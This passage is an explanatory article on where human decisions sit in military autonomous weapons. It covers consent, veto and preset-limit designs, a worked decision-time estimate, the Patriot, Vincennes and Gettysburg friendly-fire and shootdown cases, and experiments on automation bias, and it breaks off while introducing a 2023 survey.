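# Human control points in military robots and aircraft with autonomy, and how to design them

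## What a human control point is and where it can sit

A human control point is a place in a machine's sequence of actions where the machine needs a named person's decision, or where that decision can still change the outcome. The term applies to any machine that carries out part of a task by itself. In military use, these machines include uncrewed aircraft, ground robots, air-defence batteries, attack drones and software that proposes targets, and the most important decisions concern the use of force. A single missile launch can have several control points. A commander marks on a map the area where the battery may fire, a soldier must press a button an hour later before the missile leaves its launcher, and an operator can still send an abort command while the missile flies.

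Weapons that select and attack targets by themselves are already in service. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, gives examples in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026): mines, some loitering munitions (which circle over an area until they detect a target), close-in weapon systems that shoot down missiles at short range, and active protection systems. A human operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene. Even with a mine, somebody decides where to put it. It is therefore useful to ask where in the sequence the human decisions fall for any of these weapons.

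### One engagement, step by step

US forces divide an attack on a newly found target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. This engagement sequence is often called the kill chain. The list grew out of a prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, who said in October 1996 that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves". The remark became an unofficial slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

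Suppose a force is hunting a mobile missile launcher. In the find step, a sensor detects something that might be the launcher. By then, commanders have already set target priorities and named the areas where sensors should look, as the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls on them to do. A person or program must then sort the detection. The U.S. joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), gives the possible results: treat the object as a potential target, pass it to the slower planning process, keep watching it, or discard it, perhaps by entering it on the no-strike list.

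Fix means establishing what the object is and exactly where it is. The Air Force publication describes deciding what the object is as crucial to having a valid target. A person can make that decision from the imagery or confirm a classification program's result. Track means keeping the object in view while the rest of the work goes on. This step involves fewer decisions, but if the sensors lose the launcher behind a building, the crew will probably have to repeat the fix step, since the truck that comes out may be a different one.

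The formal decision to attack comes in the step called "target". Staff check the launcher against the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, which are the directives on when and how forces may fight. They also estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby and match a weapon to the target. A person with the authority then approves or refuses the attack. The U.S. Air Force notes that this can be the longest of the six steps because it has so many requirements. Those requirements also make the step tempting to shorten.

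After an attack is approved, the engage step begins. The command post sends the order to the weapon's operator, who must receive and understand it. Under *JP 3-60*, identification continues throughout the engagement in case a change in the surroundings affects the decision. The person who approves the attack and the person who releases the weapon therefore hold separate control points, close together. If the weapon accepts commands in flight, another control point lasts until it can no longer turn away.

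In the assess step, observers judge whether the weapon hit and what damage it did. After a confirmed miss, a commander may authorise a second attack, which is a new decision to use force. A machine that repeats its attack automatically relies on the original approval, given before the first explosion changed the scene.

The steps can overlap, and an aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may complete all of them with a much shorter approval process. A control point can also move from a headquarters to a cockpit without any change to the machine. Air Force doctrine places the authority to engage at the command post with the best information and direct communications to the weapon's operators, but commanders may pass it down to aircrews, along with criteria the crew must meet before releasing a weapon. For certain sensitive targets, the authority may stay above the joint force commander,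 who leads the whole operation.

### Consent, veto and preset limits

A person can hold authority over a step in three ways. Under consent, the system does not act until a person approves. Under veto, the system acts unless a person stops it in time. With preset limits, a person sets bounds on area, time, target type or number of attacks beforehand, and the system then acts alone within them.

Consent and veto can look almost the same on an operator's screen, with the same picture, the same proposed target and a button. They differ when no answer arrives in time, for example because the operator is busy with another target, jamming has cut the link, or the reply is late. Under consent the system does not attack, and the target is lost or, in air defence, a missile gets through, while under veto the attack goes ahead and may strike the wrong object. A designer has to deliberately choose the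 default on silence, meaning what the system does when no human decision arrives.

The same hardware can often run on either consent or veto. Anduril, an American defence company, makes the Altius drone, which can recognise and track targets and carry out an entire mission cycle by itself. The company has marketed it with a supervisor who can intervene if something goes wrong, which amounts to veto. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive described a stricter practice. He said that once the drone has identified a potential target, the operator makes the final call to engage or abort. The drone therefore reportedly runs on consent, though it could run on veto or with even less human control. Presumably a user could make that change through settings and procedure, so a list of what a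 machine can do doesn't show where its control points are.

With preset limits, a human decides in advance what the weapon may do. For example, an officer might permit a loitering munition to attack one type of radar, only once, within a five-by-five-kilometre square and a thirty-minute period. The ICRC wants a treaty to require limits of this kind on target types, duration, area and scale, and to confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians. It argues that the person who activates the weapon cannot tell which object it will strike, or exactly when and where, but the law still requires a human to judge whether attacks are lawful. The commander must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period, and allow for foreseeable changes such as a bus driving into the square. That is possible only if the limits are narrow enough to keep the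 number of possible outcomes small.

Sources disagree on whether such limits are enough by themselves. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input in earlier phases cannot substitute for control during use, and that militaries may need to run autonomous systems at human speed. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, includes controls on the weapon's parameters and on the environment of use among the measures that can reduce or compensate for unpredictability. Whether a limit is enough depends largely on how much the scene can change between activation and strike. A limit set an hour ago may still fit the facts on open sea far from shipping lanes, but in a town it may be out of date within a minute. Close-in weapon systems commonly combine preset limits with control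 during use, since the weapon engages only certain kinds of object and the crew can cancel or suspend an attack.

### "In", "on" and "out of" the loop

Public debate mostly uses a different vocabulary, based on a decision loop. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon needs a human command before it attacks, "on the loop" if the weapon can select and attack targets while a person supervises and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if the weapon selects and attacks targets without human input. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard human rights clinic IHRC (2013) matched these terms to the categories in the US directive on autonomy in weapon systems, though the directive's legal definitions are narrower. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use a finer scale of five levels, adapted from Noel Sharkey. At level 1, a human selects the target and starts the attack. At level 2, a program suggests several targets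 and a human chooses one. At level 3, the program selects the target and a human must approve the attack. At level 4, the program selects and attacks the target, but a human can override it. Level 5 gives the machine the most control.

| Form of authority | If no human decision arrives | Usual loop term | Level in Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The system does not act | In the loop | 3 (levels 1 and 2 also count as "in the loop") |
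| Veto | The system acts | On the loop | 4 |
| Preset limits alone | The system acts within the limits | Out of the loop | 5 |

The terms "in the loop" and "out of the loop" describe human control points only roughly. "In the loop" covers both an operator who searches the imagery and picks a target and one who presses "approve" under a target that software has picked, and who may know far less about it. DiNapoli (2026) writes in *The End of the Loop* that "out of the loop" generally means the complete absence of humans from the process, which leaves out the officer who set the area and the time limit. DiNapoli grants that the loop is appealing as a simplified picture of how people relate to automated processes.

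The list of terms also varies between sources. The guide *Principles into Practice* adds "over the loop", for strategic oversight without detailed control, and "beside the loop", for a person and a system that work as partners. Engineers also use "out of the loop" in a different sense. In *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), from the U.S. Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist, it describes people who oversee automation but have lost track of what it is doing, so they notice faults late and then need more time to diagnose them. A supervisor whose job is to be on the loop can still be out of the loop in this sense. Consent, veto and preset limits are more exact terms because each specifies what happens when the person does nothing.

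### Four functions, and the separation of flight from weapons

A machine can be highly automatic in one respect and entirely manual in another. The standard model for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far, comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). It distinguishes four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. In the hunt for the launcher, an uncrewed aircraft might point its own camera (acquisition), label the truck as a launcher (analysis), leave an officer to choose whether to attack (decision), and then guide the missile to the truck (action). Another aircraft might send raw video to a human analyst and automate only the missile's guidance. In both cases an officer must consent before the attack, but in the first that consent depends on a label that software produced.

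Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can impose new demands for coordination. An officer who once searched for launchers and now reviews a program's nominations has a different job and can make different mistakes. The U.S. Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist concludes from research on automation that people keep track of a situation more easily when software gathers information or carries out tasks than when it generates options or selects among them, especially if the software is not perfectly reliable.

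For armed aircraft and robots, the most important separation is between control of movement and control of force. Software can fly an aircraft along its whole route while a person on the ground keeps sole authority over its weapons. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, so autonomous navigation alone does not qualify. Conversely, many weapons that select and attack targets by themselves stay in one spot. Flight can also be fully automated within a narrow task. A system on F-16 fighters takes control from the pilot at the last possible instant before the aircraft would hit the ground, recovers, and hands control back, but it has no part in choosing targets.

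A specification has to state who or what has authority over each function, because "the aircraft is autonomous" and "a human is in control" can both be true of the same machine. Even then, a decision about flight can narrow a later decision about weapons, because the route affects what the sensors detect and which objects come within range.

### Why forces reduce human involvement, and how much time is left

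Armed forces have several reasons for giving people fewer decisions, and *Autonomous Horizons* sets out most of them. Some events, such as a missile attack or a computer network intrusion, happen too fast for people to respond. Jamming makes the links for direct control unreliable. Closely coordinated groups of uncrewed aircraft open up new forms of warfare. One person can supervise only a limited number of machines. Forces also want to reduce operators' manual work and the cost of employing them.

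The argument from workload is weaker than it looks. The same study describes an "irony of automation" in aviation, which means that automation often removes work in quiet phases of flight and adds it in busy ones, such as take-off and landing. It also reports that vigilance can decline after as little as 30 minutes of monitoring. A design that leaves the operator only to monitor may reduce effort, but it may also reduce the attention the operator needs to use a veto.

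The argument from speed can be put in numbers. Decision time is the number of seconds left for a person after subtracting the delays of sensing, communication and the weapon. For a defender who wants to shoot down an approaching missile or aircraft, a simple estimate is:

Decision time = (detection range − minimum intercept range) ÷ closing speed − (tracking delay + launch delay + interceptor flight time)

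Detection range is the distance at which the radar first picks up the threat. Minimum intercept range is the closest distance at which the defender's missile, the interceptor, can still stop the threat. Dividing the difference between these distances by the closing speed gives the time available for the defence. The equipment needs part of that time to establish a track, launch the interceptor and let it fly to the meeting point.

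These figures are illustrative and don't describe a real system. The radar detects the threat at 18 km, the minimum intercept range is 3 km, and the delays are 12 seconds for tracking, 3 for launch and 10 for the interceptor's flight.

| | Threat closing at 300 m/s | Threat closing at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance available | 15 km | 15 km |
| Time to cover it | 50 s | 16.7 s |
| Equipment delays | 25 s | 25 s |
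| Decision time | 25 s | −8.3 s |

Against the slower threat, a person has 25 seconds to notice the alert, read the display, judge and respond. Against the faster one, the equipment alone needs more time than there is, so even an automatic launch would come too late. If engineers cut the tracking delay from 12 seconds to 3, the total delay would fall to 16 seconds and the intercept would become just possible. The remaining margin of about 0.7 seconds would be enough for software but too short for a person. Any human decision about whether to launch would then have to come earlier, as permission for the system to fire at certain objects in a certain area.

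With these delays, the break-even speed is 600 m/s. Without faster equipment, the radar would have to detect the faster threat at 48 km to give the crew 25 seconds. Better radar cannot always provide that distance, because the horizon hides a low-flying missile until it is close. In the slower case, waiting to see whether the first interceptor hits before firing a second takes at least another ten seconds of flight, which leaves the crew fewer than 15 of their 25 seconds.

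The formula gives the time available for consent, which has to come before launch. The operator has longer to veto the shot if the interceptor accepts an abort command in flight. In the slower case, that could add most of the interceptor's ten seconds. In the faster case, with the improved tracking, the operator would have no time to approve the shot but would have a few seconds to stop a mistake. The extra time helps only if the abort function works and the operator already has reason to doubt the target.

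*Autonomous Horizons* accepts that software may have to act by itself when the person is unconscious or out of contact, when a collision is imminent, or when there is too little time for a person to respond, as with an incoming missile. In those cases it calls for a manual override and a clear display of what the system is doing. The study also treats human decision-making as a fundamental requirement for the use of weapons. For missile defence, the two positions are consistent only if the decision to switch on the automatic mode counts as the human decision, so what the person knew when they made it matters a great deal.

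### Five questions to ask of any control point

Systems as different as a missile battery and a program that proposes targets become comparable if one puts the same questions to each.

- Who decides? The answer should be a person or a post with the authority to refuse. "The operator" is too vague where one officer approves a target and another releases the weapon.
- On what information? A person who sees only the software's conclusion has little basis for rejecting it. *Autonomous Horizons* warns that poor advice from a decision aid can lead people badly astray.
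- In how much time? The relevant figure is what remains after every delay, including the lag in the control link, which for remotely operated aircraft can be two seconds or more.
- With what default on silence? The system may hold, continue, return or attack when no decision arrives, and the answer can differ between flight and weapons.
- With what means of stopping the action? A stop command needs a working path to the machine and a known last moment at which it still has an effect. For weapons that may lose contact, the ICRC proposal includes self-destruction or self-neutralisation where necessary.

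## Air defence: the Patriot in 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988

The argument from speed is strongest in air defence, and several of the worst mistakes there are publicly documented in detail. In 2003 American crews of the Patriot, a surface-to-air missile system, relied on a computer's classification and shot down a British jet and an American one. In 1988 the captain of the US cruiser Vincennes decided to fire on an airliner that his officers had reported as an Iranian fighter, although the ship's computers had tracked it correctly throughout.

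### How a Patriot battery sorted its tracks

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. But they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions and so threaten the battery.

When the radar picked up an object, the computer classified it. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how this worked for anti-radiation missiles. The computer compared the object's flight profile and other characteristics with programmed criteria, including the lack of a reply to identification friend or foe (IFF). In IFF, a ground station sends a coded question and a transponder on the aircraft answers it. IFF has several modes,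 including the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, and the encrypted Mode 4.

A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. A hostile missile, a jet with a broken transponder and a jet whose code the battery never loaded all look the same to the ground station. The classification rule still counted a missing reply as evidence that a target was hostile.

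The mode determined what the crew could do next. In semi-automatic mode, the computer proposes a target and an operator must order the launch, which is consent. In automatic mode, the computer launches at any track that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it, which is veto. The Defense Science Board describes the operating protocol in Iraq as largely automatic. In the British account, the crew decides whether to engage and then launches, which sounds more like consent. Neither published account specifies which mode the battery was in when it hit the Tornado.

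### The Tornado: one minute and one source of information

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile struck a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The Tornado was the second of a pair and had just begun its descent, at about 17,900 feet.

The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The battery interrogated the track for IFF and got no response. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. They complied with the rules of engagement for self-defence.

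The crew had time to think, since a minute is more than twice the 25 seconds in the previous section's worked example, but they had very little information to consider. They had the computer's label, and they checked it against the IFF reply. That check wasn't independent, because the computer had already used the missing reply to arrive at the label.

The RAF's Board of Inquiry examined why better information never reached the crew. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The Board thought that this picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without a working IFF. The poor connection may also explain why the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. If the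 Tornado's transponder had lost power altogether, it presumably would not have answered a Mode 1 interrogation either, but the Board still judged that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

The aircraft's crew were equally uninformed. Ground staff had checked the encrypted IFF before engine start and found it working, but investigators found no firm evidence that it responded to any interrogation during the mission. The most likely cause was a power supply failure, and some such failures triggered no cockpit warning. Procedures existed for flying home with a failed IFF, but a crew could follow them only if they knew it had failed.

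The classification criteria and the crew's training, both decided long before that night, mattered at least as much as what happened in that minute. Programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made the criteria very broad, and a Tornado descending to land fitted them. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and drilled them on generic threats rather than on false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

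The case therefore supports the criticism that a veto is of little use to a crew whose only information comes from the machine. It supports the same criticism of consent, because an operator who had to approve this launch would have seen the same symbol and lack of reply, and had the same training to trust them.

### The F/A-18, and 41,000 friendly flights

In April 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies as Lieutenant Nathan White of Abilene, Texas. Less information is public about this loss than about the Tornado. The Defense Science Board's unclassified summary doesn't describe it separately, but indicates that the system had classified the jet as an attacking ballistic missile. Tighter criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, the most obvious lesson of the Tornado shootdown, would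 therefore not have saved the F/A-18.

In a third incident, a US fighter pilot attacked a Patriot battery, thinking it was an enemy missile site. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* adds that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter and that the pilot bombed a radar in response.

The Board found three kinds of shortfall behind the three incidents, though it warned that data were often too sparse to establish exact causes. Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The air-defence systems shared far less information than their users assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's protocols, displays and software were poorly suited to the conditions of that war.

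Over 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while up to 62 Patriot fire units were in the field. Patriots engaged nine hostile ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. That is one friendly aircraft lost per 20,500 sorties, but also one for every four or five missiles engaged. When friendly sorties outnumber hostile missiles by more than 4,000 to one, a noticeable share of alarms will be for friendly aircraft, even if the rule that triggers them is almost always right. Crews that the Army has trained on missile attacks, in exercises with few false alarms, have no reason to expect that.

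### Would slower approval have let real missiles through?

Defenders of the automatic protocol can point to a good record against missiles. Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened their defended areas. The Defense Science Board counted eight engagements as successes on a conservative standard and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. The missiles were relatively slow, but their short ranges reduced the time for decisions, as did commanders' wish for high intercepts over large areas in case the missiles carried chemical warheads. The Board accepted that a largely automatic design "would be needed for heavy missile attacks".

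People have also died because crews hesitated to fire, and the US Navy had that in mind in 1988. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, commanders in the Persian Gulf received revised rules which stressed that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

But the argument does not separate the number of targets from the speed of each one. Nine missiles in 30 days is about one every three days, which gives a crew the attention to consider each shot, even if a particular missile leaves only seconds to decide. The Board recommended more operator oversight and control of the system's major actions, even though it expected future wars to be harder, with missiles and aircraft attacking together. Its summary contains no estimate of how many missiles a slower protocol would miss, so this trade-off remains a matter of judgement.

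Several of the remedies avoid the trade-off. Narrower criteria take no longer to apply than broad ones. Loading the IFF codes, sending aircraft home along protected corridors and checking a transponder after take-off all happen before the engagement begins. It is harder to decide what should happen in the seconds after a track has met the criteria. The F/A-18 case complicates the argument for both sides, because the case for automatic fire is strongest against ballistic missiles and the computer classified the jet as one.

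### The Vincennes: correct data and a wrong picture

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with about 290 people on board, took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Bandar Abbas is a joint civil and military airfield, and the flight left 27 minutes late. The ship's radar detected it almost at once, at 47 nautical miles. The first of two missiles hit it seven minutes and eight seconds later.

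The USS Vincennes carried Aegis, a combination of radar, computers and displays that tracks aircraft and guides missiles to them. Aegis recorded its tracking data on tape, so investigators could compare the data with the crew's testimony. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) presents both.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
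|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, which they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, about 12,950 ft at launch | 7,800 ft and descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | 445 knots |
| Position | Inside the 20-mile-wide airway, about 3.4 miles from its centre | Off the line that airliners usually flew |

The IFF error began with a range setting that did not follow the aircraft. The operator who identified aircraft had a separate IFF panel, which picked up replies from a chosen distance. He set it on Bandar Abbas as the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew out to sea. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying signals a long way that morning, and the panel probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft parked at the airfield. The operator saw a momentary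 Mode II code, attributed it to the airliner and announced a possible F-14. Someone then typed "F-14" as a label beside the track on the ship's large display, where everyone in the combat information centre could read it and the operator's mistake looked like part of the ship's own data.

The altitude error is harder to explain. Altitude reports over the internal voice circuit were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the petty officer who relayed tactical information began to report that it was descending. He repeated this at every break in the conversation on the circuit, and towards the end he was shouting. His own console would have shown a steady climb. Navy medical officers suggested that under stress he had unconsciously fitted the data to an attack he already expected. Investigators also thought he might have read out ranges that others took for altitudes.

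The air-warfare officer beside the captain told him as fact that the aircraft was descending. A glance at the readout on the officer's console would have contradicted this, but he trusted the men who were reporting it: "I had no reason to doubt them." Captain Will Rogers did not normally use his own readout, and the large displays could not show altitude in real time. He commanded by negation, a naval practice in which subordinates act unless the captain objects. Firing the missiles required his consent, because he had to turn the firing key, but he had only a veto over the air picture on which he based that consent.

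Rogers did use his authority to hold fire. About a minute before the aircraft reached 20 miles, an officer jumped up and said that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. At 20 miles his air-warfare officer wanted to fire, but Rogers held off because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. He spent most of the next two minutes on the gunboats and a jammed gun. To bring the other gun to bear, the ship made a hard turn at 30 knots, which threw books and loose equipment to the floor of the combat information centre.

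Other people also approved the attack. Rogers had told the regional task force commander that he intended to shoot, and the commander agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. The commander had no live data link and could not verify anything. On board, the missile supervisor asked the air-warfare coordinator to confirm the order, and he did. Somebody could have refused at each of these control points, but the approvals all relied on the same mistaken report and so added no new information.

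The warnings were also a poor test of the aircraft's intent. The ship's crew challenged it repeatedly on military and international distress frequencies, sometimes addressing an "Iranian F-14". They took the lack of an answer as a sign of hostile intent, just as silence from the Tornado's transponder was read as hostility in the Patriot case. Investigators thought the airline pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency because he was busy with his climb and with air traffic control. They also thought the wording of the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant.

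The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether correct reports would have saved the airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's command and decision system alone. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. He argued that an attacker could also send a Mode III code or climb along an airway, and that an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship. He also noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.

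The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, offers a partial comparison. Two of its crew judged the contact to be a regular passenger flight. Its captain decided the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. He based this on how close it would come to his ship, what an F-14 could do against a ship, the absence of radar emissions, and precedent. He noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, but the investigation does not list it among his reasons, so we cannot tell from his decision whether a correct altitude would have stopped Rogers from firing. His decision was also easier because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship and he was not in a gunfight.

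The crew was under real time pressure, but that does not explain the altitude error. Captain Rogers had known about the contact for roughly three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire, and the first false report of a descent came 20 to 30 seconds before that decision. Reading the altitude off a console takes a second or two, but nobody had the specific job of doing so before he turned the key.

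The Vincennes also had two Phalanx close-in guns, which can find, track and fire at incoming missiles automatically, without action by any of these people. One was out of order that morning. The other was in its automatic anti-air mode with "hold fire" on, which presumably kept the gun ready but meant it would not fire if no one gave a command.

### The Gettysburg: equipment faults that the crew did not know about

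Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The first jet had been mistaken for an anti-ship cruise missile like those the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group, had been firing at the strike group.

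As on the Vincennes, people made the decision, but this time much of their data was bad. The Gettysburg's IFF had failed intermittently for weeks, and its connection to Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share positions, had dropped out for about three hours that evening. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts that the two jets were tagged "unknown" and that observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and that the radar plane overhead had faults.

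The Gettysburg case complicates the contrast between the other two, in which the Patriot crew lacked independent information and the Vincennes crew misread good information. The Gettysburg's captain held the decision to fire but, much like the Patriot crew, lacked a sound picture of the situation. His watchstanders did not know that the IFF was down, just as the Tornado's crew had not known that theirs was. A missing reply means something different when the interrogator is broken, so an operator needs to see whether the IFF is working as well as the replies it receives.

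The means of stopping the action also failed. After a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us", the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The two launches came about a minute apart, so an order that takes five minutes is too slow to stop even the second missile.

The Navy judged this captain more harshly than it had judged Rogers. Investigators called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent" given all the information available to him, though they added that people at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup on the cruiser" and poor cohesion across the group. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident.

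### What the services changed, and whether it worked

After the Vincennes shootdown, Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large displays, an IFF panel that follows the selected aircraft, and exercises in which some targets behave like airliners. He also wanted a stronger air-warfare coordinator, and for the officer beside the captain to no longer serve as a radio talker as well. He recommended no changes to the rules of engagement. The defence secretary announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

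The 2024 Gettysburg case, 36 years later and on another Aegis cruiser, is a partial test of those reforms. A better altitude display could not have helped much with a faulty IFF and an intermittent data link. But Crowe had also asked that a senior officer confirm or reject important reports just before the captain fires, and the lack of forceful backup in 2024 looks like the same weakness. Officials told reporters that the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults and started 15 training initiatives, but they gave no measure of the results.

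The RAF's reviewing commander asked for Tornados to have an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning that covers every type of failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control of the Patriot, which required new software, displays and training. The Army tested a later software build between May 2012 and January 2013, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office.

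The absence of friendly aircraft shootdowns since then would be weak evidence that the changes worked. Suppose the chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft were still one in 20,500 per sortie, and that sorties were independent. The probability of *n* sorties without a loss would be (1 − 1/20,500)ⁿ, which falls below 5% only after about 61,400 sorties, or one and a half times as many as coalition aircraft flew in the invasion. Live exercises involve far fewer sorties. In its assessment for 2005, DOT&E wrote that evaluating a Patriot battalion requires simulators that load the system with realistic types and numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. A simulator can generate enough sorties, but its designers also have to think to include conditions such as a silent transponder, codes that nobody loaded and a battery whose radios have not yet arrived.

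## Experiments with operators who approve, veto and supervise

Experiments let researchers give many people the same task, vary the form of authority or the quality of the machine's advice, and count the mistakes, whereas an accident inquiry can study only one crew on one day. Most participants have been students or other civilians, but two studies published in 2026 come closer to military practice. One tested US Army cadets and the other used a simulated French fighter.

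### Approving or vetoing the actions of several drones

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people supervise one, two or four simulated drones under manual control, consent and veto. Researchers usually call the last two "management by consent" and "management by exception". Consent had some clear performance advantages over manual control and veto.

In an MIT experiment reported in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), each operator managed four highly autonomous drones that had to destroy a list of targets within a time limit. Operators worked with four levels of automated support, the highest of which was veto, and had to change the plan either rarely or often. Veto gave the best results on several measures, and a design team that looked only at the overall scores would probably have chosen it, but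 it also led to more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target by mistake.

The worst results came from an intermediate level, at which the software predicted when the operator would be overloaded and suggested ways to avoid it. Operators were overwhelmed because they used the display to try to perfect the whole schedule for all four drones, when they only needed to sort out the next few minutes.

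The French study *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) tested consent in simulated strike missions in a Rafale fighter, with no-fly zones, anti-aircraft missiles and a mid-air refuelling. Participants flew without assistance, then with an autopilot they could switch on, and then with an AI program whose offers to take over altitude and heading they could accept or reject. They missed 33.3% of their strikes without assistance, 12.5% with the autopilot and 8.3% with the AI program. Their average self-rated workload fell from 14.4 to 12.6 out of 20.

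These pilot study results probably overstate the AI program's benefit. Participants flew with the AI last in each round, when they had had the most practice at a mission that stayed much the same. The percentages match 8, 3 and 2 misses in 24 attempts, so the sample may have been very small. The program took over only altitude and heading, so the study is weak evidence about consent to an attack.

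### Choosing a Tomahawk missile to redirect

Mary Cummings, who also worked on the MIT experiment, studied operators' decisions about retargeting missiles. The US Navy was designing a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that could change targets in flight, and expected to launch up to 128 missiles in a single strike. When an urgent new target appeared, an operator would have to choose which missile to divert, and might have to give up its current target.

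Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether software should rank the possible missiles for the operator. Their 64 participants were engineering students who had about an hour and a half of training and passed a quiz. Each student made two decisions from a printed table of missiles and targets, one with the computer's ranking and one without it. The ranking was shown by a circle beside each of three candidate missiles, shaded from white for a poor fit to black for the best. For half of the students, the algorithm's recommendation was wrong because it could not take a piece of intelligence into account.

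Students decided significantly faster with the ranking, but they were not significantly more accurate. When the ranking was wrong, more of them chose the wrong missile (p = 0.024). They took no longer over a wrong recommendation than over a correct one, which suggests that the conflict with the intelligence report did not make them stop and think. The p-value may be unreliable, because it comes from a test for paired answers and the correct and wrong rankings seem to have gone to different students.

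Cummings and Guerlain cite a similar result from aviation. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied how pilots respond to icing in flight. Pilots with a decision aid did better than unaided pilots when its advice was correct, and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder recommended displays that only present information, unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

The Tomahawk designers largely followed that advice. In the next prototype, the software found every missile that could reach the new target in time, and the operator chose among them without a ranking. This split makes sense because software is good at long searches with definite answers, such as checking the fuel and warhead of up to 128 missiles. Choosing the best missile can depend on facts that nobody has entered into the computer, such as a warning that another target is about to appear. The designers planned to reconsider the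 ranking after seeing how operators used the prototype.

### Automation bias in identifying aircraft

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to report. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to trust it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment that looked for both in 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

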